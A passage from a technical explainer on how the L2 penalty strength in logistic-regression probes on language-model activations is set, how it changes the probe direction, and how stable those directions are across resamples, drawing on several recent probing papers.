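A fixed C therefore gives a different λ when n changes. Goyal, Cen and Ho chose C using 3,000 examples in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026). Reusing that C with 100 examples, the smallest number in their lie-detection experiments, would make λ 30 times larger.

Whether to hold C or λ constant as the number of examples n grows depends on the case. An L2 penalty is equivalent to a normal prior on the weights, centred at zero. Fixing C keeps this prior the same, so a growing dataset outweighs it, while fixing λ strengthens the prior in proportion to n. Any report of how the direction changes with n has to state which of the two was fixed, because otherwise readers can't separate the effect of more data from the effect of a weaker penalty. scikit-learn's "balanced" class weights don't change the conversion between C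 and λ, because they sum to n over the training examples.

Papers also use the same letters for different things. Wang and colleagues write the penalty as α‖w‖², without the half, so their α is λ/2. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues call 1/C the regularisation, without a factor of n. Gao and colleagues define λ on the mean loss for their main experiments but use λ = 1/C in one appendix table, where the values reach 100,000.

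### The offset and the solver

The penalty should not apply to the offset b. Penalising b pulls the dividing plane towards the origin, which has no special meaning in activation space. If the activations lie far from the origin, fitting distorts w to compensate for a b that is too small. Most scikit-learn solvers leave b unpenalised, but liblinear penalises it. Standardising the activations first centres them on zero, so penalising b matters less.

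A solver stops when the slope of the objective falls below a tolerance or it reaches its iteration limit. scikit-learn's default limit is 100 iterations, and Wang and colleagues raised theirs to 1,000. Fits with weak penalties take longest because the objective is almost flat in many directions. When Gao and colleagues repeatedly refitted an untuned probe on sentiment data, 16 of the 20 fits at the first layer they evaluated in Gemma 7B reached the iteration limit. A simple way to check whether a fit has finished is to refit with a tolerance ten times smaller and compute the cosine between the two directions. If the cosine is visibly below 1, the first fit had not finished.

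Stopping the solver before it converges acts somewhat like a stronger penalty, because the weights start at zero and grow as the solver runs. Some people stop early on purpose instead of setting λ. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) compares the weights that gradient descent passes through with the L2-penalised weights as λ falls to zero. On separable data, both sets of weights grow without limit and turn towards the max-margin direction. The distance between the two paths shrinks to zero under one assumption about the data, but can grow without limit if that assumption fails. A given number of steps therefore has no dependable equivalent in λ, and its effect also depends on the step size and the solver. A direction is easier for other people to reproduce if λ is set explicitly and the solver runs until it converges.

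### Choosing λ on held-out examples

Training loss can't be used to choose λ, because it is always lowest with the weakest penalty. The usual method is to fit the probe at many values of λ, score each fit on held-out examples, and keep the value with the best score. The candidates are spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, because going from 0.01 to 0.02 matters about as much as going from 1 to 2. The range of candidates was too narrow if the best value is at either end of it.

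With few examples, a single validation set is too small to trust. Cross-validation splits the data into k parts, fits on all but one, scores on the part left out, and averages over the k choices of that part. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (2025) tuned C this way with three parts. Kantamneni and colleagues adapted the method to the amount of data:

| Examples | How they chose C |
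|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | highest AUROC on the training examples themselves |
| 4–12 | leave two out at a time |
| 13–128 | six-fold cross-validation |
| more than 128 | one split, 80% for training and 20% for validation |

In the first row, nearly every candidate penalty strength separates the two or three points, so the grid and the tie-breaking rule determine which one is selected.

Related examples have to stay on the same side of every split. If one paraphrase of a statement is in the training set and another is in the validation set, a probe that has memorised the statement can score well on the second paraphrase, which makes the weak penalties that allow memorisation look better than they are. Goyal and colleagues kept all examples of the same statement in one fold.

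Having statements about the same subject in both the training and test sets doesn't always inflate the scores. Gao and colleagues reran their test on CounterFact, the set of factual statements, with all statements about a subject kept on the same side of the split. Their tuned probe's mean best-layer accuracy rose from 84.3% to 85.8%. xRFM, a nonlinear classifier, rose from 82.3% to 85.8%, which eliminated the linear probe's lead of 1.94 points. This may be because true and false statements often share a subject, so a classifier that learns to associate "Eiffel Tower" with truth from a true statement gets the false one wrong.

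The choice of λ also depends on the score used for selection. Accuracy is the coarsest of the three usual scores. With 160 validation examples it moves in steps of 0.6 points, so many values of λ tie. AUROC, which Wang and colleagues and Kantamneni and colleagues used, is much finer because 160 balanced examples give 6,400 pairs. It also doesn't depend on the length of w, which suits someone who only wants the direction. Log loss, which Goyal and colleagues used, almost never produces ties, but it does depend on the length of w. If two penalties give the same direction, the one with better-calibrated probabilities has the lower log loss. This is useful for a monitor that reports probabilities but irrelevant to a steering vector. None of the three scores can reveal a confound that the validation set shares with the training set, so conflict cases are used to check for one.

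When several penalty strengths tie on validation score, the strongest is a sensible default. A longer weight vector doesn't improve the score, and a stronger penalty keeps the direction closer to the mean difference. Statisticians often choose the strongest penalty whose score is within one standard error of the best. At 90% accuracy on 160 examples, the standard error is 2.4 points, so anything above 87.6% would qualify. On an easy concept, the tied values can span several powers of ten. Validation scores then can't determine which of those directions to use, and the honest course is to report the cosine between the directions at the two ends of the range.

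### RAPTOR

RAPTOR, the procedure that Gao and colleagues proposed in 2026, puts most of these steps together. For one layer and 1,000 labelled texts it works like this:

1. Split the texts into 640 for training, 160 for validation and 200 for testing, with the same class balance in each.
2. Standardise the last-token activations using the 640 training texts.
3. Fit the probe at 100 values of λ, from 10⁴/640 (about 16) down to 0.01/640 (about 0.00002). In scikit-learn's terms, C runs from 0.0001 to 100. Each fit starts from the previous solution, which saves time.
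4. Keep the λ with the highest validation accuracy. A weaker penalty replaces a stronger one only if it does strictly better, so ties go to the strongest.
5. Refit on the training and validation texts together, using λ × 640/800. If step 4 picked 0.1, the refit uses 0.08.
6. Divide each weight by its coordinate's standard deviation and scale the result to length one.

The adjustment in step 5 keeps C constant. The other defensible choice is to refit with the original λ, and with this split the two values of λ differ by only 20%.

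Gao and colleagues tested the procedure on six instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and on six datasets, using five random splits. The main comparison was with the same probe at λ = 1/n, which is scikit-learn's default of C = 1. Tuning raised mean accuracy by 3.52 points averaged across layers and by 3.08 points at the best layer. The gains were very uneven. These are best-layer accuracies in per cent, averaged over the six models:

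| Dataset | C = 1 | Tuned λ | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common claims, true or false | 67.1 | 73.4 | 69.9 |
| HateXplain (hate speech) | 70.2 | 76.1 | 69.9 |
| CounterFact | 80.0 | 84.3 | 79.8 |
| Film-review sentiment | 92.9 | 94.2 | 91.0 |
| Sarcastic headlines | 91.7 | 92.6 | 86.7 |
| Cities and their countries | 99.4 | 99.3 | 98.8 |

Tuning improves the probe by about six points on the two hardest datasets but makes no difference on the easiest. On common claims, the default probe does worse than the mean difference, which has no fitted weights, and the tuned probe does better than both. This suggests that C = 1 is too weak a penalty for these data. The mean-difference figures are slightly too low because the threshold was simply the midpoint between the two class means.

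The experiment shows that its fixed penalty, the default C = 1, is a poor baseline. When a paper reports that a new method beats "logistic regression", the method may have beaten it only at C = 1. The experiment doesn't show that every layer needs its own search, because a single stronger penalty for all layers might have produced much of the improvement.

The tuned probe, RAPTOR, also compared well with more elaborate methods. At the best layer it averaged 86.64%, against 86.37% for xRFM and 84.89% for GCS, which represents a concept as a distribution over many directions. Averaged over all layers, xRFM scored 0.03 points higher than RAPTOR. RAPTOR was much faster to fit than both, though slower than the probe with a fixed penalty or the mean difference. It needs 101 fits per layer, or 6,464 for one dataset and one split on the 64-layer Qwen model, but each fit is a small convex problem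 that can be solved on a single CPU.

### Comparing published settings

Published penalty strengths range from nothing at all to values that sound enormous. Converted to λ on the mean loss, the settings look like this:

| Work | Setting as published | Equivalent λ |
|---|---|---|
| Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues | no penalty | 0 |
| Natarajan and colleagues | λ = 1 | 1 if the loss is a mean |
| Wang and colleagues | α from 0.25 to 32 | 0.5 to 64 |
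| Goyal and colleagues | C from 0.001 to 10 | 0.33 to 0.00003 at n = 3,000 |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | C from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵ | about 120 to 10⁻⁸ at n = 819 |

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues left out the penalty because nobody knows how the activations that represent concepts are distributed, so any prior would be a guess. But because all their concepts were separable, the solver and its stopping rule introduced an assumption in place of the prior.

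Natarajan and colleagues found λ = 1 best in a sweep, but how strong a penalty that is depends on whether their objective sums or averages the loss over examples. They trained on about 400 examples, from roughly 200 facts under two prompts, so λ = 1 with a summed loss is equivalent to about 0.0025 with a mean loss.

C = 0.001 is similarly ambiguous. With 1,000 texts it gives λ = 1, but if every token counts as an example and the texts average 65 tokens, λ is only 0.015.

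The effect of a given λ depends on the scale of the activations. If every activation doubles in size, the weights can halve without changing any score, and the penalty falls to a quarter of its previous value. Raw activations tend to get larger in later layers, so a fixed λ regularises less strongly there unless the activations are standardised first. To make a setting reproducible, a paper has to report λ, the objective, n, what counts as one example, and how the activations were scaled.

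### L1 and elastic-net penalties

The L1 penalty, also called the lasso, replaces the sum of squared weights with the sum of the weights' absolute values. The L2 penalty pulls each weight toward zero in proportion to its size, so the pull weakens as the weight shrinks, and weights rarely reach exactly zero. The L1 pull stays the same as the weight shrinks, so many weights end at exactly zero.

L1 and L2 penalties treat correlated coordinates differently. Suppose two coordinates are identical and their weights must sum to 1. L2 spreads the weight evenly, because the squared length is 0.5 for the weights (0.5, 0.5) and 1 for (1, 0). The absolute values sum to 1 in both cases, so the L1 penalty is the same. When the coordinates are only nearly identical, changing a few examples can switch which one L1 selects. The elastic net adds both penalties together. It still sets weights to zero, but it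 tends to keep or drop correlated coordinates as a group, and it adds a second strength to tune.

L1 makes most sense when individual coordinates are meaningful. Kantamneni and colleagues used L2 for probes on raw activations and L1 for probes on SAE latents, where they expected only a few latents to matter. Wang and colleagues used L1 to find out how few coordinates a probe needs to detect grammaticality. They joined the activations of all layers into one long vector, strengthened the L1 penalty until only a chosen fraction of the weights was non-zero, and then refitted the probe on those coordinates with an L2 penalty, since L1 also shrinks the weights it keeps. Probes on 0.01% of the coordinates, about ten, still worked well. Probes on random subsets of the same size also worked, though less well, so the ten selected coordinates are not the only place where the model stores the information.

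## How penalty strength changes the direction

Raising the penalty strength λ shortens the probe's weight vector and changes its direction. Probes trained on the same activations with different penalties can have different directions even when they are equally accurate. With a very strong penalty, the direction approaches the difference between the class means. With a very weak penalty, it approaches the max-margin direction if the training classes are separable. If they overlap, it approaches the mean difference corrected for how activations vary within each class.

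### The condition at the optimum

At the best weights, the slope of the objective is zero. Differentiating the mean log loss and the penalty with respect to w gives

λw = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ) xᵢ

where the sum runs over the n training examples. The residual yᵢ − pᵢ is the error in the predicted probability. If the probe gives a probability of 0.9, the residual is 0.1 for a positive example and −0.9 for a negative one. The weight vector is thus a sum of training activations, with positives added and negatives subtracted, and each activation counts in proportion to how badly the probe predicts it.

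Because the offset b carries no penalty, the residuals also have to add up to zero. The positives' residuals therefore have the same total size as the negatives'. Writing R for that total divided by n,

λw = R × (weighted mean of positives − weighted mean of negatives)

where each positive has weight 1 − pᵢ and each negative has weight pᵢ. So at every penalty strength, the probe direction is a difference between two means. Changing λ changes which examples count most in those means.

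### Strong penalties

As λ grows, w shrinks towards zero and the activation has less and less effect on the score. Every predicted probability approaches the base rate π, the share of positives in the training set. All positives then have the residual 1 − π and all negatives −π, so the weights within each class are equal and

w ≈ π(1 − π)(μ₊ − μ₋)/λ

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the classes' mean activations. This is the mean-difference direction. Class imbalance affects its length through π(1 − π), but not its direction.

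Tanay and Griffin (2018) reach the same result geometrically in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*. When w is short, the scores cover such a narrow range that the log loss is almost a straight line. Moving an example further to the correct side then lowers the loss by nearly the same amount whether or not the probe already classifies it correctly. The best direction therefore maximises the average distance of the examples from the dividing plane, counting distances for misclassified examples as negative. With classes of equal size, this average is half the length of the mean difference times the cosine of the angle between w and the mean difference, so it is largest when w points along the mean difference.

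At any λ, the probe direction stays within 90 degrees of the mean difference. The log loss is convex and decreases fastest from w = 0 along the mean difference, so any w with a lower loss must have a positive dot product with the mean difference.

### Weak penalties on separable data

If the data are separable, w gets longer as λ falls, and the predicted probabilities approach 0 and 1. A positive example with score s has residual 1/(1 + eˢ), which is close to e⁻ˢ for large s. Examples far from the dividing plane therefore lose influence much faster than examples near it.

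The earlier probe scores its training examples at +1 and −1 when w has length 1. At λ = 0.01, the best length is about 3.4, and an extra example twice as far from the plane would have a residual 1/28 as large as the others'. At λ = 0.0001, the best length is 7.2, and the extra example's residual would be about 1/1,400 as large. As λ approaches zero, the examples nearest the plane dominate both weighted means, and the direction of w approaches the max-margin direction.

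A four-point example shows the difference. The positives are (1, 0) and (3, 6), and the negatives are (−1, 0) and (−3, 0). The class means are (2, 3) and (−2, 0), so the mean difference is (4, 3). The nearest opposing points are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the max-margin direction is (1, 0). The two directions are 37 degrees apart, and both separate the four points perfectly. The vertical component of the mean difference comes entirely from (3, 6), which lies far from the separating plane and so has little influence when the penalty is weak.

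Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent converges to the max-margin direction without any penalty. They call this an implicit bias because it comes from the algorithm rather than from a term in the objective. After t steps, the weights are log t times the max-margin vector, plus a remainder that stays bounded for almost all datasets. The error in the direction shrinks like 1/log t, while the loss shrinks like 1/t. Going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the loss about a thousandfold but only halves the error in the direction, so a solver can stop at a negligible loss while the direction is still changing.

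The direction also changes slowly as λ falls, because the length of w grows only with the logarithm of 1/λ. Soudry and colleagues credit Rosset and colleagues (2004) with proving that the penalised direction tends to the max-margin direction as λ falls to zero. At any fixed λ above zero, the two directions generally differ, so separable training data alone don't make an ordinary L2-regularised probe a max-margin classifier.

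Ji, Dudík and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses*, extended the result beyond the log loss. For any convex, strictly decreasing loss on separable data, gradient descent and the penalised solutions converge to the same direction, if either converges to a direction. For the log loss this is the max-margin direction, because the residuals shrink exponentially with the score. The direction may differ for a loss that shrinks like 1/s, where s is the score. An example twice as far from the plane as another then has about a quarter of its influence, however long w becomes, so distant groups of examples still affect the direction.

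These proofs cover probes without a separate offset b. Appending a constant 1 to every activation adds an offset, but gradient descent then finds the maximum margin in the enlarged space. Soudry and colleagues point out that this amounts to penalising b as well as w, and can give a different direction from the usual max-margin classifier.

### Weak penalties on overlapping classes

If the classes overlap, w stays finite even without a penalty. Suppose the activations in each class follow a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance matrix Σ, and the class means differ by Δ = μ₊ − μ₋. The log odds that an activation x is positive are then the difference between two quadratic functions of x. Because the classes share Σ, the quadratic terms cancel and leave a linear function with weights Σ⁻¹Δ. With unlimited data, unpenalised logistic regression finds these weights. Their direction is Fisher's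 linear discriminant, the direction along which the class means are furthest apart relative to the spread within each class.

For such classes, the condition at the optimum also gives the directions in between. It requires the average of the residual times the activation, which Stein's lemma supplies. For a Gaussian x with mean μ, the lemma states that the average of (x − μ)g(w·x) equals Σw times the average slope of g. The residual y − p has slope −p(1 − p) as the score changes, so the condition becomes

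λw = RΔ − hΣw

where h is the average of p(1 − p) over all examples. Solving for w gives

w ∝ (Σ + (λ/h)I)⁻¹Δ

where I is the identity matrix. Replacing the log loss with half the squared difference between label and score gives nearly the same formula,

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δ

The logistic and squared-loss probes therefore go through the same directions as λ changes, but at different values of λ. For balanced classes, h is close to 0.25 when every probability is near one half, and it falls towards zero as the probabilities approach 0 or 1. A logistic λ of 0.01 corresponds to a squared-loss λ of 0.04 when h = 0.25, and to a squared-loss λ of 1 when h = 0.01. So if two concepts have the same Σ and their probes use the same λ, the probe for the more easily separated concept is closer to the mean difference.

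Real activations are not exactly Gaussian and training sets are finite, so the squared-loss formula only approximates a logistic probe. The approximation is reasonable at intermediate penalties and exact in the strong-penalty limit. In the weak-penalty limit, the two directions can differ when there are fewer examples than dimensions. The estimated Σ then has directions in which the training examples of each class do not vary. As λ falls to zero, the squared-loss direction tends to the part of Δ that lies in those directions, as Sadeghi and Becker (2026) note in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. This limiting direction gives every positive training example one score and every negative another, which minimises the squared loss because that loss also penalises scores that overshoot the label. The log loss does not penalise overshooting, so the logistic probe tends to the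 max-margin direction instead.

The L2 penalty changes the direction of w because it applies to the weights. Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*, studied a penalty on large scores and proved that, for Gaussian data, the best direction under it is Σ⁻¹Δ at every penalty strength. In simulations with heavier-tailed noise, the direction changed abruptly when they introduced the penalty and then stayed nearly constant as they strengthened it, while the length of w kept changing.

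### A two-dimensional example

Suppose the class means differ only in the first coordinate, so that Δ = (1, 0), and let

Σ = [[3.49, 4.32], [4.32, 6.01]]

The two coordinates have a correlation of 0.94 within each class. The stand-in formula gives a direction proportional to (6.01 + λ, −4.32). The last column assumes that each class has a Gaussian distribution.

| Squared-loss λ | Probe direction | Angle to Δ | AUROC |
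|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.81, −0.58) | 36° | 0.87 |
| 1 | (0.85, −0.52) | 32° | 0.85 |
| 10 | (0.97, −0.26) | 15° | 0.71 |
| 100 | (1.00, −0.04) | 2° | 0.65 |

With balanced classes, the last two rows correspond to a logistic λ of about 2.5 and 25.

When the penalty is weak, the second coordinate gets a large negative weight even though its average is the same in both classes. It shares much of the first coordinate's noise, so subtracting it cancels some of that noise. As the penalty grows, this correction disappears and the AUROC falls.

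The eigenvectors of Σ show why the correction disappears. They are perpendicular directions along which the activations vary without correlation. Here, one is (0.6, 0.8), with variance 9.25, and the other is (0.8, −0.6), with variance 0.25. The mean difference has a component of 0.6 along the first and 0.8 along the second. The formula divides each component by its variance plus λ:

along (0.6, 0.8): 0.6/(9.25 + λ)

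along (0.8, −0.6): 0.8/(0.25 + λ)

At λ = 0, the low-variance component is 49 times as large as the high-variance component, so the probe direction is almost the same as (0.8, −0.6). At λ = 10, it is 2.5 times as large. As λ grows further, the ratio approaches 1.33, the same ratio as in Δ.

The penalty multiplies each component's unpenalised size by variance/(variance + λ), so low-variance components shrink first as λ grows. Setting λ to 0.25 halves the low-variance component but reduces the high-variance one by less than 3%. If the variances of a model's activations span several powers of ten, the direction can keep changing as λ varies over a similarly wide range.

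Tanay and Griffin saw this pattern in images of handwritten digits. They trained support vector machines, linear classifiers with a different loss from logistic regression, on every pair of digits at 81 penalty strengths. With strong penalties, the classifier was parallel to one based on the mean difference. As they weakened the penalty, the classifier fitted the training images better by tilting towards directions of low variance. Test error was lowest at an intermediate strength. At the weakest settings, the direction depended on a few misclassified training images, and the weight vector was hard to interpret.

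The largest possible angle between the two ends of the range, Δ and Σ⁻¹Δ, depends on κ, the largest variance along any eigenvector divided by the smallest. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) proves that the cosine between them is at least 1/κ. In the example, κ is 37, so the bound is 0.03, while the actual cosine is 0.81. The sharpest possible bound is 2√κ/(κ + 1), which gives 0.32, or an angle of at most 71 degrees. If κ is 10,000, the angle can reach 89 degrees. For any κ, the angle is zero if Δ lies along a single eigenvector.

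By the same calculation, the probe in the stand-in approaches the mean difference only when λ is much larger than the largest variance. The strongest penalty in the search by Gao and colleagues was about 16, which for balanced classes corresponds to a λ of about 64 in the stand-in. In a model with 4,096 standardised coordinates, the total variance is 4,096. If one direction accounts for 5% of this, its variance is about 205, and a λ of 64 shrinks the probe's component along it by only about a quarter, so even this strong a penalty may leave the probe some way from the mean difference.

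### How standardisation changes the limits

After standardisation, the strong-penalty limit is the mean difference of the standardised activations, Δⱼ/sⱼ for coordinate j. Mapping the weights back to the original activations divides by sⱼ again:

wⱼ ∝ Δⱼ/sⱼ²

In raw units, the limit is therefore the mean difference with each coordinate divided by its variance, which can point in a very different direction from the raw mean difference. In the earlier example, the standard deviations are 10 and 0.5. If the class means differ by one standard deviation in each coordinate, the raw mean difference is (10, 0.5), almost entirely along the first coordinate. The limit after standardisation is (0.1, 2), which is almost entirely along the second coordinate and at an angle of 84 degrees to the raw mean difference.

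The stand-in formula becomes

w ∝ (Σ + λD)⁻¹Δ

in raw units, where D is a diagonal matrix of the coordinates' variances sⱼ². As λ falls to zero, D drops out. For overlapping classes with enough data, the weak-penalty limit is therefore Σ⁻¹Δ with or without standardisation. For separable data, standardisation changes this limit too, because rescaling the coordinates changes distances and so which examples lie closest to the plane.

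Mapping the weights back to raw units doesn't make a probe fully comparable with a mean difference because, as *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) points out, the regularisation still depends on the standardisation. A low cosine between a standardised probe and a raw mean difference may come from the penalty, the rescaling or both. Comparing the probe with Δⱼ/sⱼ² as well helps separate the two effects, because the probe approaches that direction as the penalty grows.

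### Why accuracy can stay flat while the direction turns

In the two-dimensional example, AUROC falls from 0.87 to 0.65 as the direction turns by 36 degrees. If Δ is ten times as long, (10, 0), and Σ stays the same, the stand-in gives the same directions, because the length of Δ does not affect them. But AUROC is then above 0.9999 at every penalty strength, and accuracy with the best threshold ranges from 99.6% to 100%. When the class means are far apart relative to the spread within each class, many directions classify almost perfectly.

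Accuracy can also change little with the probe's direction when the classes overlap more. Suppose activations vary equally in all directions and the class means are four standard deviations apart. Turning the probe by an angle θ away from the best direction multiplies the separation by cos θ. At 20 degrees, this factor is 0.94 and accuracy falls from 97.7% to 97.0%. A few hundred test examples are too few to detect that difference reliably.

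Gao and colleagues analysed L2-regularised logistic regression in an idealised model where activations are Gaussian and vary equally in every direction. For a given true weight vector, accuracy depends on the penalty strength λ only through α/σ, where α is the length of the fitted weights' component along the true vector and σ is the length of the perpendicular component. Two penalty strengths that give the same accuracy therefore give probes at the same angle to the true direction. The probes can still differ from each other, because their perpendicular components can point in different directions. Two directions that each have a cosine of 0.8 with the true one can be up to 74 degrees apart.

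Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the probe direction can also change a lot with little effect on the scores. Cosine similarity counts every coordinate equally, but for a given weight, a coordinate that varies less has less effect on the scores. If the second of two coordinates has a standard deviation of 0.01 and the same mean in both classes, the weights (1, 0) and (1, 1) give almost identical scores, even though they are 45 degrees apart. This angle matters when someone adds the vector to activations or compares it with other vectors. For instance, the SAE latents closest to a probe direction can change with C.

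### Measurements on language models

Testing this on a language model requires both the AUROC and the direction at each penalty strength, but papers often report only one. *Detection Without Correction* (2026), for example, reports only the AUROC. It varied C from 0.001 to 10 for probes that detect hallucinations, and AUROC changed by at most 0.8%. The paper concludes that the hallucination direction is a robust linear feature. The experiment shows that detection is robust to the penalty, but the direction could still have changed a great deal over that range.

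Sadeghi and Becker measured AUROC along the stand-in path. They used activations from the last token of each text in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. The two concepts were the sentiment of Yelp reviews and the truth of answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. For each model and concept, they computed (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δ at 13 values of λ from 0.001τ to 1,000τ, where τ is the average within-class variance per coordinate. They added the mean difference as the end point.

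AUROC on new examples was highest near λ = τ, at 0.96 to 0.98 in all six combinations of model and concept, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Correcting for within-class variation therefore raised AUROC considerably on these data. Sadeghi and Becker computed the directions from a formula instead of training logistic probes, so the peak may be at a somewhat different λ for trained probes. The direction with the highest AUROC is also not necessarily the one closest to the concept direction.

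A raw λ means little on its own because τ can differ greatly between models. Their values of τ were about 0.01 for the Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 for Gemma. A λ of 1 on raw activations is therefore 100τ for Llama, which puts the direction well towards the mean difference, but only about 0.0002τ for Gemma, which puts it close to the opposite, weak-penalty end.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports the cosine between the logistic and mean-difference directions, averaged over layers. For compassion, it was 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama and 0.80 in Qwen, where the honest and dishonest examples overlapped more. The paper attributes the lower figure to this overlap, which makes the probe turn away from the mean difference to improve its accuracy. The formula for Gaussian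 classes supports this, because overlap keeps h large and so weakens the effective penalty λ/h. However, differences in the shape of Σ could also lower the cosine, and a comparison at one penalty strength cannot distinguish the two causes.

The two estimators can also find different directions when they classify equally well. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained deception probes on Llama 3.1 8B with pairs of identical statements that followed either an honest or a deceptive system prompt. With scores averaged over tokens, the logistic and mean-difference probes both had an AUROC of 1.000 on new statements from the same source. Yet the two directions had very different effects when added to the model's activations, which suggests that they were not nearly the same. The logistic probe used standardised activations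 and the mean difference used raw ones, so the penalty is not the only possible cause. The penalty's strength is also uncertain, because the published λ = 10 is equivalent to only about 0.02 on the mean loss if Bajwa and Poesio summed the loss over their roughly 490 training texts.

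## How much the direction varies from sample to sample

A probe's direction depends on its training examples as well as on the penalty. If a researcher splits a dataset in half at random and fits a probe to each half, the two probes can be equally accurate on new examples and still point in clearly different directions. This happens because each probe learns the accidental differences between positives and negatives in its own half. For example, the positives might mention food more often in one half and be slightly longer in the other. Activations have thousands of coordinates in which such differences can occur. On new examples, the accidental differences each probe learned add about the same amount of noise to both probes' scores, so the accuracies match.

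Directional stability is the average absolute cosine similarity between directions refitted on different subsamples. The absolute value treats opposite directions as identical. But the labels determine which way a probe points, so a negative cosine is a real disagreement, and the signed average is the more conservative measure.

### Trading variance for bias

The two-dimensional example in the previous section had variances of 9.25 and 0.25 along its eigenvectors. Suppose a third direction has a variance of 0.0001, and the true class means are equal along it. With 50 examples per class, the measured means still differ along this direction by about 0.002 by chance. The squared-loss formula divides this difference by the variance plus λ. At λ = 0, the chance component of the weights is 0.002/0.0001 = 20, while the largest real component is 0.8/0.25 = 3.2. The probe therefore points mostly along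 a direction unrelated to the concept, and a fresh sample could reverse that component's sign.

At λ = 0.25, the chance component falls to 0.008 and the real one to 1.6. The penalty also introduces bias, moving the average direction over many samples away from the one that unlimited data would give without a penalty. The bias here is about 1 degree at λ = 0.25 and 21 degrees at λ = 10. A moderate penalty removes most of the variance with little bias because it shrinks low-variance directions first, where chance differences distort the probe most.

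### RAPTOR's theory of stability

Gao and colleagues also used their idealised model, in which activations are Gaussian and vary equally in every direction, to study how much probes differ between samples. They assume that a "logistic teacher" assigns the labels, which means that each label is positive with the probability that a logistic probe with the true weight vector would give. They also assume that the number of examples n and the number of dimensions d both grow without limit while the ratio n/d stays fixed.

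With v as the unit vector along the true weights, the components α and σ from the previous section give the fitted weights as

w = αv + σu

where u is a unit vector perpendicular to v. The length of w is √(α² + σ²), so its cosine with the true direction is

α/√(α² + σ²)

A second probe, fitted to an independent sample of the same size, has the same α and σ but a different perpendicular direction u′. The dot product of the two weight vectors is α² + σ²(u·u′). Independent random directions are almost perpendicular when d is large, so the second term is close to zero, and the cosine between the probes is about

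α²/(α² + σ²)

The cosine between the two probes is the square of each probe's cosine with the true direction, so the angle between the probes is always larger than the angle between either probe and the true direction. If α = 3 and σ = 2, each probe has a cosine of 0.83 with the true direction (34 degrees), and the two probes have a cosine of 0.69 with each other (46 degrees). With noise-free labels, a probe's error rate in this model is its angle to the true direction divided by 180 degrees. Both probes are therefore 81% accurate, but they classify 26% of examples differently.

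The values of α and σ depend on n/d, the penalty and the strength of the signal, through three equations that have to be solved numerically. The strong-penalty limit is simpler. There the probe is a mean difference, and with noise-free labels α/σ = 0.80 × √(n/d). For d = 4,096 this gives:

| Examples | Cosine with the truth | Cosine between two probes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 62% |
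| 4,096 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 71% |
| 16,384 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 82% |

The strongest penalty isn't generally the best, even in this model, where it doesn't bias the direction. A moderate penalty lets the probe correct for chance correlations between coordinates in its sample, which a plain mean difference can't do.

On real activations, Gao and colleagues tested the theory's account of accuracy but not its formula for the cosine. They varied n at two layers of two models on three datasets, and compared measured accuracy with a predictor based on the theory. The median correlation was 0.90. This is weaker support than it looks, because they reported results for the penalty strength that gave the best rank correlation in each setting, and the predictor used scores measured on the same activations. Since d was fixed within each setting, the test also couldn't show whether accuracy depends on n/d or only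 on n.

### Refits that share most of their data

Gao and colleagues measured stability directly on three models (Qwen2.5 3B and 32B, and Gemma 7B) and six datasets, which gives 18 pairs of model and dataset and 768 layer-by-dataset combinations. For each combination, they dropped a random 20% of the training and validation examples, refitted every method, and repeated this 20 times. They chose the tuned probe's penalty again each time, so its stability score includes any instability in that choice. The table gives the median stability and mean accuracy over the 18 pairs, both averaged over layers.

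| Method | Stability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.99 | 73.4% |
| GCS | 0.95 | 76.4% |
| Probe, tuned λ | 0.90 | 80.1% |
| Probe, C = 1 | 0.81 | 76.5% |

Tuning the penalty improved both stability and accuracy compared with keeping it fixed. The tuned probe was more stable in 15 of the 18 settings, and the other three were nearly tied. The gain was largest on Gemma, where stability on sentences about cities rose from 0.74 to 0.86. The mean difference was the most stable method and the least accurate, as expected of an estimator with low variance and high bias.

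These stability figures are higher than independent samples would give, because two refits that each keep 80% of the data share about 80% of their examples, and therefore most of their sampling noise. For a mean difference, the shared examples alone would produce a cosine of 0.80 even if the data were pure noise, and a measured 0.99 corresponds to about 0.95 between independent samples of the same size. This conversion doesn't apply to fitted probes, some of which had cosines as low as 0.68. *Asymptotics of resampling without replacement in robust and logistic regression* (2024) derives the correlation between logistic fits on overlapping subsamples when n and d are of similar size, and shows how to estimate it from data.

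The same problem affects the bootstrap, which draws a new sample of the original size with replacement. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained a probe for each of six moral concepts on 32 pairs of texts, using the 2,048-dimensional activations of OLMo-2 1B. He refitted each probe on 200 bootstrap samples and called a direction stable if its mean cosine with the full-data direction exceeded 0.8. Directions from most later layers met this threshold. Those from the first six layers mostly scored between 0.74 and 0.80, although accuracy was near perfect at every layer.

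A threshold of 0.8 is lenient for this test. If the 32 pair differences were pure noise at right angles to each other, a mean difference would still have a cosine of about 0.71 with its bootstrap refits. For a max-margin direction, the cosine would be about 0.80, because repeating an example doesn't change the direction. The early layers' scores are therefore hard to distinguish from noise.

### Refits that share no topics

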